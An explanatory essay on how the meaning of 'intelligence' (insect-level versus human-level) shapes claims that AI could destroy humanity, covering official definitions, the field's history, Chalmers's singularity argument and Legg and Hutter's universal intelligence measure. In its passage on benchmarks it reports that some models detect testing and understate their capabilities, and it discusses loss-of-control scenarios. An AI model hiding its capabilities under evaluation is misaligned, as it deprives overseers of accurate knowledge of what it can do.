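# Human-level or insect-level: what "intelligence" means in claims that AI is dangerous

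## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is intelligence in a machine rather than in a living thing. "Artificial" means only that people built the machine, which could have any level of capability. The term covers a program that steers a small robot round a table leg, and it would also cover a machine that outdid every living scientist. But people who argue about the dangers of AI usually take the term to mean a machine at least as capable as a human, an assumption that goes back to the early history of the field. They seldom state this assumption, though whether a warning about AI sounds sensible or absurd can depend on it.

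A threat claim is a statement that AI could cause a stated harm, usually human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Suppose Ruth and Karim read the sentence "AI could destroy us" in a newspaper. Ruth thinks it is true and frightening, while Karim thinks it is silly. When Ruth reads "AI", she pictures a machine that out-plans governments by predicting what ministers and generals will do and preparing responses. Karim pictures a robot about as clever as a beetle, which can cross a room, find its charger and get up after a fall.

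Ruth and Karim may agree on every fact. Both think that a machine able to out-plan every government would be extremely dangerous if it worked against people, and that a beetle-like robot would not end the human species. They might even agree on when engineers could build either one. They differ only on the standard of comparison, which is the being or group against which a person measures a machine's intelligence. Ruth uses governments as her standard, and Karim uses a beetle.

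The disagreement disappears if we replace the word "AI" in the sentence with the machine each reader has in mind. Both agree that a machine that out-plans governments could destroy us, and that a robot as clever as a beetle could not. They would have a real and more interesting disagreement if Karim thought that even the planning machine could not destroy us, perhaps because it would still need people to run its power stations.

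### The basic terms

Official definitions of AI differ on whether the term includes a level of ability. *What is AI?* explains the definition that member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised in 2023. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. This definition covers simple systems as well as complex ones, and Karim's robot easily meets it. The OECD adds that a simple system can still carry risk.

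*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda that more than 100 contributors produced after a meeting in May 2026. Its glossary defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish goals" and AI as "non-biological intelligence". A beetle accomplishes goals, so a machine that matched one would also be intelligent to some degree under this definition.

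The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AI by a human standard, as machine-based models or systems that can perform tasks which "typically require human intelligence". Crossing a room without bumping into the furniture doesn't require human intelligence, so Karim's robot arguably falls outside this definition. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired this international report and also sat on the steering committee for the Singapore document, so it is hard to read the difference as a dispute between rival camps. Probably neither group was trying to settle what "AI" means. The Singapore glossary warns that its definitions apply only to that document, which covers only general-purpose systems. The document therefore also excludes machines like Karim's, but because of its choice of subject rather than its definition of "AI".

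The broad sense of "AI", which implies no particular level of intelligence, is more useful for judging claims that AI is dangerous, because a speaker who uses it has to say how capable the machine in question is.

An agent is, roughly, an AI that takes actions as well as answering questions. In the Singapore glossary, Bengio and colleagues describe one as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. It might create files, take actions on the web or hand work to other agents. The word has no widely accepted definition, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which works with five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. A beetle would meet most of these, so "agent", like "artificial",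 leaves the level of ability open. The word matters to threat claims because an agent can act without a person, whereas a program that only answers questions needs someone to act on its answers.

A benchmark is a standard test, often with a numerical score, that lets researchers compare AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. Some benchmarks have a built-in standard of comparison. One that Bengio and colleagues describe in the Singapore document rates models by the software tasks they can reliably complete, sorted by how long the tasks take human professionals: seconds for answering a question, minutes for writing a function, hours for implementing a complex protocol. The score therefore compares machines with professionals, even when people quoting it don't mention this. Bengio and colleagues warn of consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest agents can do and what they do reliably in real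 work. They also report that some models can tell when someone is testing them and may then understate their capabilities, so a score can be too low as well as too high.

Narrow AI does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. General-purpose AI does many different kinds of task. "General" describes the range of tasks, though people often hear it as "human-like", and a machine can be general without being very capable. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is still narrow, because it can do nothing else. A beetle is a modest generalist, because it can find food, avoid predators and get round obstacles with a tiny brain.

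"Human-level" means matching humans, and a complete claim needs to include which humans, on which tasks and by which test. For example, a machine might translate as well as an average bilingual adult but much worse than a professional translator. "Insect-level" means matching an insect, and a complete claim needs to make clear whether that refers to an insect's behaviour (Karim's meaning), the size of its brain or the behaviour of a whole colony.

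Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks, usually about as well as humans. Definitions differ on how wide that range must be. The Singapore glossary of Bengio and colleagues requires "most cognitive work", while the international report by Bengio and colleagues requires all or almost all cognitive tasks. A machine could meet one definition but not the other, which is part of why people dispute whether AGI has arrived. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Ruth's machine might plan better than every government but write poor poetry, so it need not be superintelligent in this sense.

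"Destroy us" also needs defining. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects the simpler proposal that an existential catastrophe is just the extinction of the human species. One of her reasons is that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. Extinction is therefore a catastrophe, in any sense that bears on a decision, only if it comes earlier than it had to. The clause about future prospects covers cases where people survive, such as a world in which machines make every important decision and people can never take that power back.

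That last case is close to what researchers call loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase in the international report for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Loss of control might or might not lead to extinction, so Ruth and Karim could agree about the machine and still have different harms in mind.

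### Three questions that people run together

People arguing over claims that AI is dangerous tend to mix up what intelligence is, how much of it a machine has, and how much of it a given harm requires. They can settle the first question only by choosing a definition and defending it, because experiments can't determine which definition to use. Researchers answer the second by testing the machine. Answering the third requires breaking the harm scenario into steps and working out what the machine would need to do at each one.

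Whether a machine could cause a particular harm depends on whether it can do what that harm requires. People often argue that a machine that only predicts the next word is not really intelligent and therefore cannot be dangerous. But a machine could fail a demanding definition of intelligence and still break into a computer network, provided it had the skills to do so. People also often argue that a machine could take over the world because it has proved theorems that no mathematician could prove. They are treating the skill that was measured as though it were the main one needed to take over the world.

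Specialists leave the same gap. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that some of the literature offers high-level arguments and speculative scenarios, with little systematic checking of whether the abilities they describe are plausible. Many evaluations report performance numbers without linking them to loss of control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess and reduce, so this gap is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one.

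A required ability is a specific thing a machine must be able to do for a step of a threat argument to hold. Ruth's machine must be able to predict how governments will respond to it, and it must have some way to carry out its plans, through people or other machines. A high score in mathematics might be weak evidence that it can predict those responses, but it would be almost no evidence that it has a way to carry out its plans.

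### Where things stand in December 2026

The leading AI models are better than people at much of mathematics and software work, but they still make errors that people do not. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that in October OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced results on 372 long-standing mathematical problems out of about 4,000 it had given its agents. A machine-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November.

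In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them, and models from several companies got it wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated runs and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The researchers designed the test to expose failures, developing each family of questions from one that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of vision, also found weaknesses in this area. On almost 62% of its counting questions, all eight models were wrong in all three runs, before the researchers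 added OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra.

People have blind spots too. *FlowBench* (2026) contains questions about the layout of a scene after something in it has moved. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, people were right 71.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. They answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only rough. Many of the human errors came from answering as if nothing had moved.

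A machine has an uneven profile, which researchers also call "jagged", if its abilities are far above human performance on some tasks and below it on others. This makes the question "how intelligent is this machine?" awkward, because a single answer would have to average its performance on the Riemann hypothesis with its performance on the coffee mugs. It also means that Ruth and Karim could each find true examples to support the view they started with.

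### Six steps for judging a threat claim

The order matters, because each step needs the answer to the one before it.

1. Read the word. "Artificial" tells the reader that people built the machine. "AI could destroy us" is an unfinished sentence until someone says how capable a machine it is about.

2. Choose a definition of intelligence and write it down. "Ability to accomplish goals" is one candidate. Others ask for more, such as the capacity to reflect on which goals are worth having.

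3. Fix the standard of comparison. Ruth should say "better at planning than any government", and Karim "about as good as a beetle at getting around a room". "Human-level" on its own will not do, for the reasons given above.

4. Find the required ability. Go through the story of the harm and ask what the machine must be able to do at each point. Then look for evidence about that ability in particular, and set aside impressive scores on anything else.

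5. Check that the meaning stays constant. An argument can begin with "intelligent" in the sense in which a chess program is intelligent and finish with the sense that fits Ruth's machine. If the word has changed its meaning on the way, the conclusion does not follow, even if every sentence is true in some sense.

6. Rerun the argument under other standards: an insect, an average adult, the best experts, a superintelligence. If the conclusion holds under all of them, the choice of standard made no difference. If it holds only for a machine that out-plans governments, the claim is about machines of that sort, and whoever makes it owes the reader a reason to think that someone will build one.

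## Why "artificial intelligence" came to mean human-level

### Two senses of "artificial"

In *Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Robert Sokolowski (1988) points out that "artificial" has two senses. An artificial flower is only paper that looks like a flower, while artificial light is real light that people made. Sokolowski thinks that critics of AI use the word in the first sense, because they believe the machine only gives an illusion of thinking. Supporters use it in the second. They believe the machine really thinks, though perhaps not as people do, much as a car really moves but not like a rabbit.

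Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wanted to get rid of the sense that "artificial" has in "artificial flowers". His dictionary listed "sham", "spurious" and "trumped up" among the word's synonyms. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) asks readers to take it "in as neutral a sense as possible", to mean man-made. He notes that people sometimes call glass coloured to look like sapphire "artificial", but call a man-made gem that a chemist could not tell from sapphire "synthetic". The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, makes the same distinction between artificial flowers and synthetic diamonds, and concludes that "synthetic" would describe the field's aim better. The entry on *Artificial Intelligence* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the neutral sense as "made, not grown".

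Neither sense of "artificial" implies a particular level of intelligence. In the neutral sense, light from a pocket torch is as artificial as light from a stadium floodlight, and Karim's beetle-like robot has artificial intelligence if it has any intelligence at all. The imitation sense sets no minimum level either, since a paper daisy is as artificial as a paper orchid.

An artificial flower imitates a flower, but the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't specify whose intelligence the machine is supposed to imitate. Beetles, crows and people may all have some intelligence, so the reader has to decide, and most readers probably think of a person.

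### The human standard in the early texts

The mathematician Alan Turing also had a person in mind. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) found the question "Can machines think?" too unclear to discuss, and he compared settling it by studying how people use the words to taking a Gallup poll. He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator questions a man and a woman who are out of sight, reads their typed answers, and tries to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

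One of Turing's sample answers shows how closely the machine must imitate people in the game. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the imaginary machine pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing presumably made the mistake on purpose, since an instant, correct answer would reveal the machine. He also notes that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once, because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic.

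Turing also raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "very strong" but set it aside because it would not apply to a machine that played the game well. That reply is fair if the game is only one way to show that a machine can think. But the game gives no information about anything below the human level, because a beetle, a beetle-like robot and a brick would all fail at the first question. Turing did not treat the game as a definition of machine intelligence, but anyone who does is using a scale that starts at the human level.

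The name "artificial intelligence" came five years later, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon requested funding for a summer study at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Nothing in that conjecture is specific to humans, since an insect that learns the way back to its nest also shows an aspect of learning.

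In their next sentence, they say they hope to get machines to handle language and abstract ideas, improve themselves, and "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans". Near the end of the full proposal, in a passage that Rapaport quotes, they describe the aim as a machine whose behaviour people would call intelligent "if a human were so behaving".

Minsky kept this wording in 1968, when he defined AI as the science of "making machines do things that would require intelligence if done by men". In a reply to another researcher, also titled *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Rapaport (2020) argues that we can drop "if done by men". The definition is still grammatical after the cut, but the phrase gave readers a way to tell which things require intelligence, and without it they need another way.

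Two textbooks from 1971 also defined artificial intelligence by reference to humans. Nils Nilsson wrote of tasks "normally requiring human intelligence", and James Slagle of behaviour that we call intelligent when we see it in human beings (both quoted in Rapaport, 2022, *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"*). Bengio and colleagues used nearly the same wording as Nilsson in the international report of 2026.

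These definitions all use humans to pick out the tasks, but none requires a machine to match humans across the board. A program that only plays good chess satisfies Minsky's definition, because good chess takes intelligence in a person, though the program is nowhere near human-level in general. Much of the later confusion probably comes from people moving, without noticing, from "does something that takes intelligence in a person" to "is as intelligent as a person". Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell asked for something much closer to human level, using humans to set the range of the machine's abilities as well as the kind of task. In a 1976 passage that the computer scientist Pei Wang quotes in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, they said that by general intelligent action they meant "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action".

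McCarthy was among the dissenters. In a 1974 review that appears in Rapaport's collection, he wrote that AI researchers should study problem solving "independently of its realization in animals or humans".

McCarthy's fullest statement is *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for the general public. He defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He adds that it occurs in varying kinds and degrees in people, many animals and some machines, and he refuses to treat it as a yes-or-no matter. If researchers understand the mechanisms behind a task well, a program can perform that task impressively, and McCarthy would call such a program "somewhat intelligent". This definition strongly favors Karim's position.

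McCarthy then asks whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that doesn't refer to human intelligence. "Not yet", he answers, because researchers can't say in general which kinds of computation they want to call intelligent. He also asks whether AI aims at human-level intelligence and answers "Yes", though he notes that many people in particular research areas are much less ambitious.

McCarthy used "AI" for machines of many levels of intelligence and took human level to be the field's final goal. The two are consistent, just as a treatment that only eases a cough is still medicine even though medicine aims at health. But someone who remembers the goal and forgets the definition will think "AI" means a machine as capable as a person.

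### Why humans became the default

The best-documented explanation is that McCarthy chose the name to announce the goal. In his recollections of *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he describes an earlier collection of papers he worked on with Shannon, *Automata Studies*. Shannon wanted a modest title, which ruled out any phrase suggesting machine intelligence, and McCarthy found many of the papers they received pedestrian. So when he had to name the summer study, he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast" and chose "artificial intelligence". Newell and Simon kept calling their own work "complex information processing" for some years, but McCarthy writes that the field eventually accepted the importance of putting its long-term goal in its name.

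McCarthy was recalling this three decades later, and he warns that he had not interviewed anyone or looked at documents. Simon remembered the origin differently and thought someone at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had coined the phrase. The 1955 proposal has the phrase in its title, which supports McCarthy's account of where the field got its name. The motive he gives also fits what he and his colleagues wrote in the proposal, though that doesn't prove it.

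A second explanation is that humans are the clearest proof that intelligence of this kind can exist. An engineer who wants a machine to understand speech knows the task is possible because people do it. Wm Leler reasoned this way in a 1985 newsgroup post, which Rapaport includes in his collection. Leler defined AI as the attempt to solve problems that have no known efficient solution but that we know can be solved, typically because some intelligence already solves them. His example was recognising animal faces in pictures, which even infants can do.

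One post can't show what the founders thought thirty years earlier, and its argument doesn't single out humans, since Leler wrote of "some intelligence". A beetle is proof that a tiny brain can steer a body through clutter, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks later built robots on the same idea. But humans are the only proof we have for abilities such as mathematics and fluent language, which were closer to the founders' interests. By McCarthy's account, the only programs with results to report at Dartmouth were one that proved theorems in logic and one that learned to play checkers.

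Usefulness is another possible explanation, since people mostly want machines to do work that people now do. The record supports this in part. McCarthy and colleagues wanted machines to take on problems "reserved for humans", and the note on Rochester in their proposal mentions his interest in tasks that previously only people could do. However, this explains why researchers chose human tasks, but not why anyone would expect a machine with the whole human range. McCarthy gives a counterexample in his questions and answers. MYCIN, a program of 1974, identified bacterial blood infections and proposed treatments. Within its limits it outperformed medical students and practising doctors. It worked with bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but had no representation of patients, doctors, hospitals or death. A hospital could have found it useful without anyone supposing that it was like a human physician.

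The human standard probably lasted mainly because there was no other agreed measure. McCarthy's "Not yet" shows that as late as 2007 a leading researcher knew of no definition that didn't depend on humans. Wang argues that people first used the concept of intelligence for human beings, so a definition that didn't fit a normal human would define something else. He adds that a definition also fails if it makes non-human intelligence impossible, because people already talk sensibly about the intelligence of animals, groups and possible extraterrestrials. Wang cites a survey that found hundreds of definitions. Some researchers have proposed formal ones that don't mention humans, but none has become the common standard. Without a shared scale, a writer has to compare the machine with something every reader knows, such as people.

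The popular explanation is that the human-level meaning came from fiction. Fiction may well have shaped what the public pictures on hearing "AI", but this is conjecture. People told stories about artificial beings in human shape long before computers existed. Rapaport mentions the Golem of Jewish legend, a statue that comes to life when someone inscribes the right Hebrew words on it, and Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot". His collection also contains a 1992 joke that AI is "making computers act like those in movies". None of these examples shows that stories changed what the term meant. McCarthy lists science fiction in the field's prehistory but gives it little credit. He says robots made good stories, but a story needs ideas only about what a robot would do to the world, not about how to build one.

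Another conjecture is that the standard for calling something AI rose as machines improved. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported in 1971 a colleague's suggestion that AI is a collective name for problems we don't yet know how to solve by computer. In a 1994 post that he described as cynical, the programmer Dick Keene recalled that windows, menus and the mouse had once counted as AI techniques. If people stop calling a task AI once a computer can do it, the term will increasingly refer to what only humans can still do. Neither Michie nor Keene drew that conclusion, and nobody seems to have measured the change.

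### How writers on risk made the assumption explicit

Careful writers on the risks of AI have often specified that they mean human-level machines. The best-known example is *The Singularity* (2010), in which the philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one far beyond that, say as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

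Chalmers uses these terms to argue that superintelligence is coming. His premises are that there will be AI before long (within centuries), that AI will lead to AI+ soon after (within decades), and that AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that. The third premise rests on the statistician I. J. Good's idea that a machine better than humans at designing machines could design an even better one. Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research.

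The argument depends on this stipulation. If we read "AI" in the broad sense, the first premise is trivial, because chess programs and speech recognisers already existed in 2010. The second premise loses its support, because the existence of a chess program gives almost no reason to expect a machine cleverer than every human within decades. Chalmers's definition makes the second premise plausible and makes the first a serious prediction that he has to defend. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

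Chalmers defines "AI", so a reader of the whole paper will know what he means. But the claim that "there will be AI, and soon after there will be superintelligence" can mislead when someone repeats it without the definition.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), a blog post about the same debate, uses "AI" to mean a machine with human-level cognitive capacities, though it notes that "AGI" would help avoid confusion with programs that are highly competent in a narrow domain. In a chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote out "human-level AI", which keeps its meaning much better when quoted, and promised to define it more precisely.

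The *Artificial intelligence* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, says that some authors use "AI" imprecisely to mean human-level AI. It defines artificial intelligence as the set of intellectual capacities "characteristic of human beings" when machines have them. That definition would exclude Karim's robot too, because getting round a table leg is not especially characteristic of human beings.

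### The opposite habit in law and everyday speech

Lawmakers and advertisers use "AI" for almost any capable software. The OECD's definition of an AI system allows the system's objectives to be "explicit or implicit" and adds that systems differ in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. According to the OECD, the term typically covers machine learning and knowledge-based approaches, and applications such as computer vision, speech recognition and robotics. Neither the definition nor the list sets a minimum level of ability. The most demanding condition is that the system must infer how to produce its outputs. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system in almost the same words and also sets no minimum level.

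These definitions set the scope of rules. In its explanatory memorandum, the OECD (2024) says its definition is meant to state what counts as an AI system for the purposes of its Recommendation on AI, which is a much narrower task than explaining intelligence. Regulators also have a good reason to define AI broadly, because a program that wrongly refuses people loans can ruin lives without being clever. If the definition covered only systems at or above human level, the law would not apply to most of the software regulators worry about.

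Usage is even looser in the commercial world, where Wang observes that "intelligent" often just means "more powerful" or "better". Rapaport found that the popular press of the early 2020s mostly used "AI" for data mining and for programs that learn patterns from very large collections of data.

A newspaper can therefore report that AI is sorting job applications and, on another page, that AI could destroy us, and use the word correctly in both stories. Karim, who has just read about the job applications, will find the second story ridiculous. Ruth may find it more alarming than she would have before, because AI evidently already exists.

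### A substitution test

Readers can check which sense of "AI" an author has in mind by replacing "AI" with "insect-level AI" and asking whether the author would still assert the sentence. Here "insect-level" can describe, as it does for Karim, a machine that behaves about as capably as a beetle.

The OECD's remark that AI systems vary in their autonomy is also true of insect-level systems, so it doesn't depend on any particular level of intelligence.

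In his questions and answers, McCarthy asks whether an AI system might bootstrap itself to higher and higher intelligence by thinking about AI, and replies that he thinks so. This couldn't work for a beetle-like machine, which can't think about AI at all. McCarthy evidently had a far more capable system in mind, and he practically says so when he adds that "we aren't yet at a level of AI at which this process can begin".

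Chalmers's argument shows why a reader should test every step with "insect-level AI" in place of "AI". Chalmers would surely accept "There will be insect-level AI", because it claims much less than his own first premise. But nothing he says supports "If there is insect-level AI, there will soon be a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human". A reader who tested only the first premise would wrongly conclude that the level made no difference.

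Ruth's sentence, "AI could destroy us", also fails the test, since she agrees with Karim about the beetle-like robot. This shows only that the machine she has in mind must have more than an insect's abilities, not that it must be human-level. It might be far better than any person at finding flaws in software and still be unable to count coffee mugs.

Some sentences don't need the test because they already state a level. The EA Forum page says that AI systems more capable than humans at all intellectual tasks would arguably be the most significant development in human history. Adding "insect-level" to that sentence would make it contradict itself.

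## Choosing a definition of intelligence

The substitution test can show that a sentence is about a machine with more than an insect's abilities, but "more" means little until we decide what to measure. Wang distinguishes two kinds of definition. A dictionary definition describes how people already use a word, so we can check it with a survey. A working definition proposes a use for some purpose, and we can judge it only by how well it serves that purpose. Wang wants to guide people who build AI, whereas a reader of threat claims wants to know what a machine could do. Both need a working definition, and Wang's four criteria for a good one suit either purpose.

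### Wang's criteria

Wang borrowed the criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set them out in 1950 while looking for a definition of "probability". A good definition stays similar to ordinary usage, so it shouldn't count a program that only sorts a list as intelligent. It is exact enough for people to decide whether something is intelligent, or how intelligent it is. It is fruitful, meaning that people can use it, for example to design a system or predict a result. It is also simple, though Carnap thought this mattered least.

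In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) grades six definitions by the same criteria. To judge fruitfulness, one of the criteria, Chen asks whether researchers can test the definition at a reasonable cost, and whether a good result in the test predicts good performance outside it. Chen also shows how a definition can do well on some criteria and still be useless. For example, defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be simple and exact, but nobody means that by the word.

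A definition can also depart from ordinary usage for a good reason. In Carnap's example, "fish" once covered almost everything that lived in the sea. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept, which excluded whales and seals, because it was more useful in their science.

### Resemblance to humans

The most familiar approach is to count a machine as intelligent if it is enough like a person. Some researchers require the machine to go through the same kinds of internal state as a human brain. Others, following Turing's imitation game, consider only its behaviour.

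Defining intelligence as resemblance to humans starts from the clearest example we have. But humans are a sample of one, as *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) points out, so researchers must separate what any general intelligence would need from what humans merely happen to have. This definition rules out that separation because it makes every human trait part of the standard.

Wang makes a similar point about flight. "To fly" and "to fly as a bird" are different engineering goals, and an engineer who confused them would reject many good designs.

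A test of resemblance can measure the wrong thing. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reports that a human once failed a Turing test, and one judge explained that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. The result also depended on who the judges were, which makes the test less exact. Some people set a standard that no machine could meet. An essay from the Long Now Foundation describes critics who consider an AI model only a simulacrum of an intelligent thing, whatever it does. No test result could count for or against that view, so it scores badly on fruitfulness.

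Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* observes that researchers have judged animal minds by comparing them with human infants or by giving them tasks that suit human strengths. The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, think the concept itself is the problem. They regard "intelligence" as a label for a jumble of separate traits that helped our ancestors survive, and as mainly a synonym for humanness.

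In people, these traits develop together, so a child who uses tools skilfully can usually also count a little and wait for a reward. A sea otter uses tools too, but this doesn't show that it can count. We can safely assume that a stranger who talks fluently can also plan a dinner, but we learned that rule from humans, and it may not hold for machines. Desmond and Haslam may well be right that "intelligence" doesn't refer to a single thing. We can still write a working definition, because it only has to specify one of the traits.

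### Achieving goals

Legg and Hutter surveyed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common features. They settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". McCarthy's definition also referred to goals, but the wide range is important here. As Legg and Hutter note, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player if someone had changed the rules of chess, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

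Without that requirement, we have only a list of problems, and someone has to decide which ones belong on it. Wang describes one common answer, which is to include whatever only a human mind can solve. But that list shrinks each time a computer solves one of the problems, much as windows, menus and the mouse stopped counting as AI.

The goal-based definition is simple and doesn't mention humans. Its main weakness is that it may cover more than people ordinarily call intelligent. Chen makes this objection to definitions based on adapting to an environment, and counts Legg and Hutter's as one of them. Bacteria adapt, some viruses infect several species, and tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure. Jumping spiders vary their hunting movements to suit their prey. Chen says people usually credit such creatures with little or no intelligence.

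The spiders are a poor counterexample, however. Desmond and Haslam describe jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*, which plan a complicated route to their prey and follow it even when the prey is out of sight. Many people would call that intelligent once they knew about it. The tardigrade is a better example, since it survives by being tough and doesn't need to choose well.

Another of Chen's objections, aimed at definitions based on problem-solving, also applies here. An ordinary person placed inside a robot with enormous strength and speed could achieve many more goals, but nobody would say the person had become cleverer. Legg and Hutter's formal version largely avoids this objection. In their framework an agent only sends and receives symbols, so the robot belongs to the environment, and every agent they test would get the same one. The example is still a useful warning about threat claims,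 because a machine given a factory to run can become more dangerous without becoming more intelligent.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The symbol π stands for the agent, which is formally a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the probability of each possible action.

The letter μ stands for an environment, which is a rule for what the agent observes next and how much reward it gets. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. It then observes how the coins land and gets a reward if its guess was correct. Because the environment determines what earns a reward, it also contains the goal.

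V(π, μ) is the agent's expected score, the total reward it would collect on average in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap the total at 1, so in an endless coin game the prizes would have to shrink from round to round. If a perfect run of guesses earns 1 and the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head has an expected score of 0.5.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ. This is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because the shortest way to describe it is usually to write it out.

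The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to each environment. It halves with each extra bit of complexity, so the simplest environments count the most. The sign Σ means that we multiply score by weight in each environment and add up the results. Legg and Hutter include all of the infinitely many environments that a computer could simulate and that respect the cap on reward. The total, Υ (a capital upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

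The weights must be unequal because a finite total can't be divided equally among infinitely many environments. Simpler environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. Under this weighting, agents that make the simpler guess score higher on average.

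*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting is awkward for judging danger. Ruth is worried about an environment that includes ministers, generals and their likely responses to a plan, and a program describing all of that would be enormously long, so the formula would give that environment almost no weight.

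Nobody can compute Υ exactly. Finding K requires knowing that no shorter program gives the same result, and no general method can tell whether a shorter program that is still running will eventually do so. Legg and Hutter accept this and present the formula as a definition, not a test. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test from it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a longer calculation can get closer to the true value but never reach it. Chen objects to adding up results this way on more practical grounds, because no tester can list every environment and task, so any sample may misrepresent the rest.

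### A toy case

To see how the formula works, suppose there are only three environments. A bee-like agent does very well in the simplest and fails completely in the most complex, while a broad agent does fairly well in all three.

| Environment | Complexity K | Weight 2^(−K) | Bee-like agent's score | Broad agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
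| C | 7 | 0.0078125 | 0 | 0.8 |

The bee-like agent's total is 0.225 + 0.0125 + 0 = 0.2375, and the broad agent's is 0.175 + 0.05625 + 0.00625 = 0.2375, so they are equally intelligent by this measure. The broad agent's success in environment C adds very little to its total, but if a threat argument depended on success there, only the broad agent would be worth worrying about.

Suppose we choose a different reference machine. A task that takes one line in one programming language may take ten in another, and complexities vary between machines in the same way. On the new machine, A and B each take 3 bits and C still takes 7, so A and B now each have a weight of 0.125. The bee-like agent's total falls to 0.1375 and the broad agent's falls to 0.20625, which is 50% higher. On another machine, where the complexities are 2, 5 and 7, the bee-like agent scores higher, with 0.23125 to the broad agent's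 0.209375, even though both agents behave the same way on every machine.

Researchers often have good reason to ignore the choice of machine. One universal machine can imitate another, given a suitable translation program of fixed length. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states the resulting theorem that changing the machine changes K by at most a constant. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that theorists in this area therefore treat the choice as largely insignificant and prove only results that hold for every universal machine.

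But K appears in the formula as an exponent, so adding a constant to K multiplies the weight. A difference of one bit halves or doubles the weight, as in the toy case, and a difference of ten bits changes it by a factor of 1,024. Changes like these can reverse the ranking of two agents.

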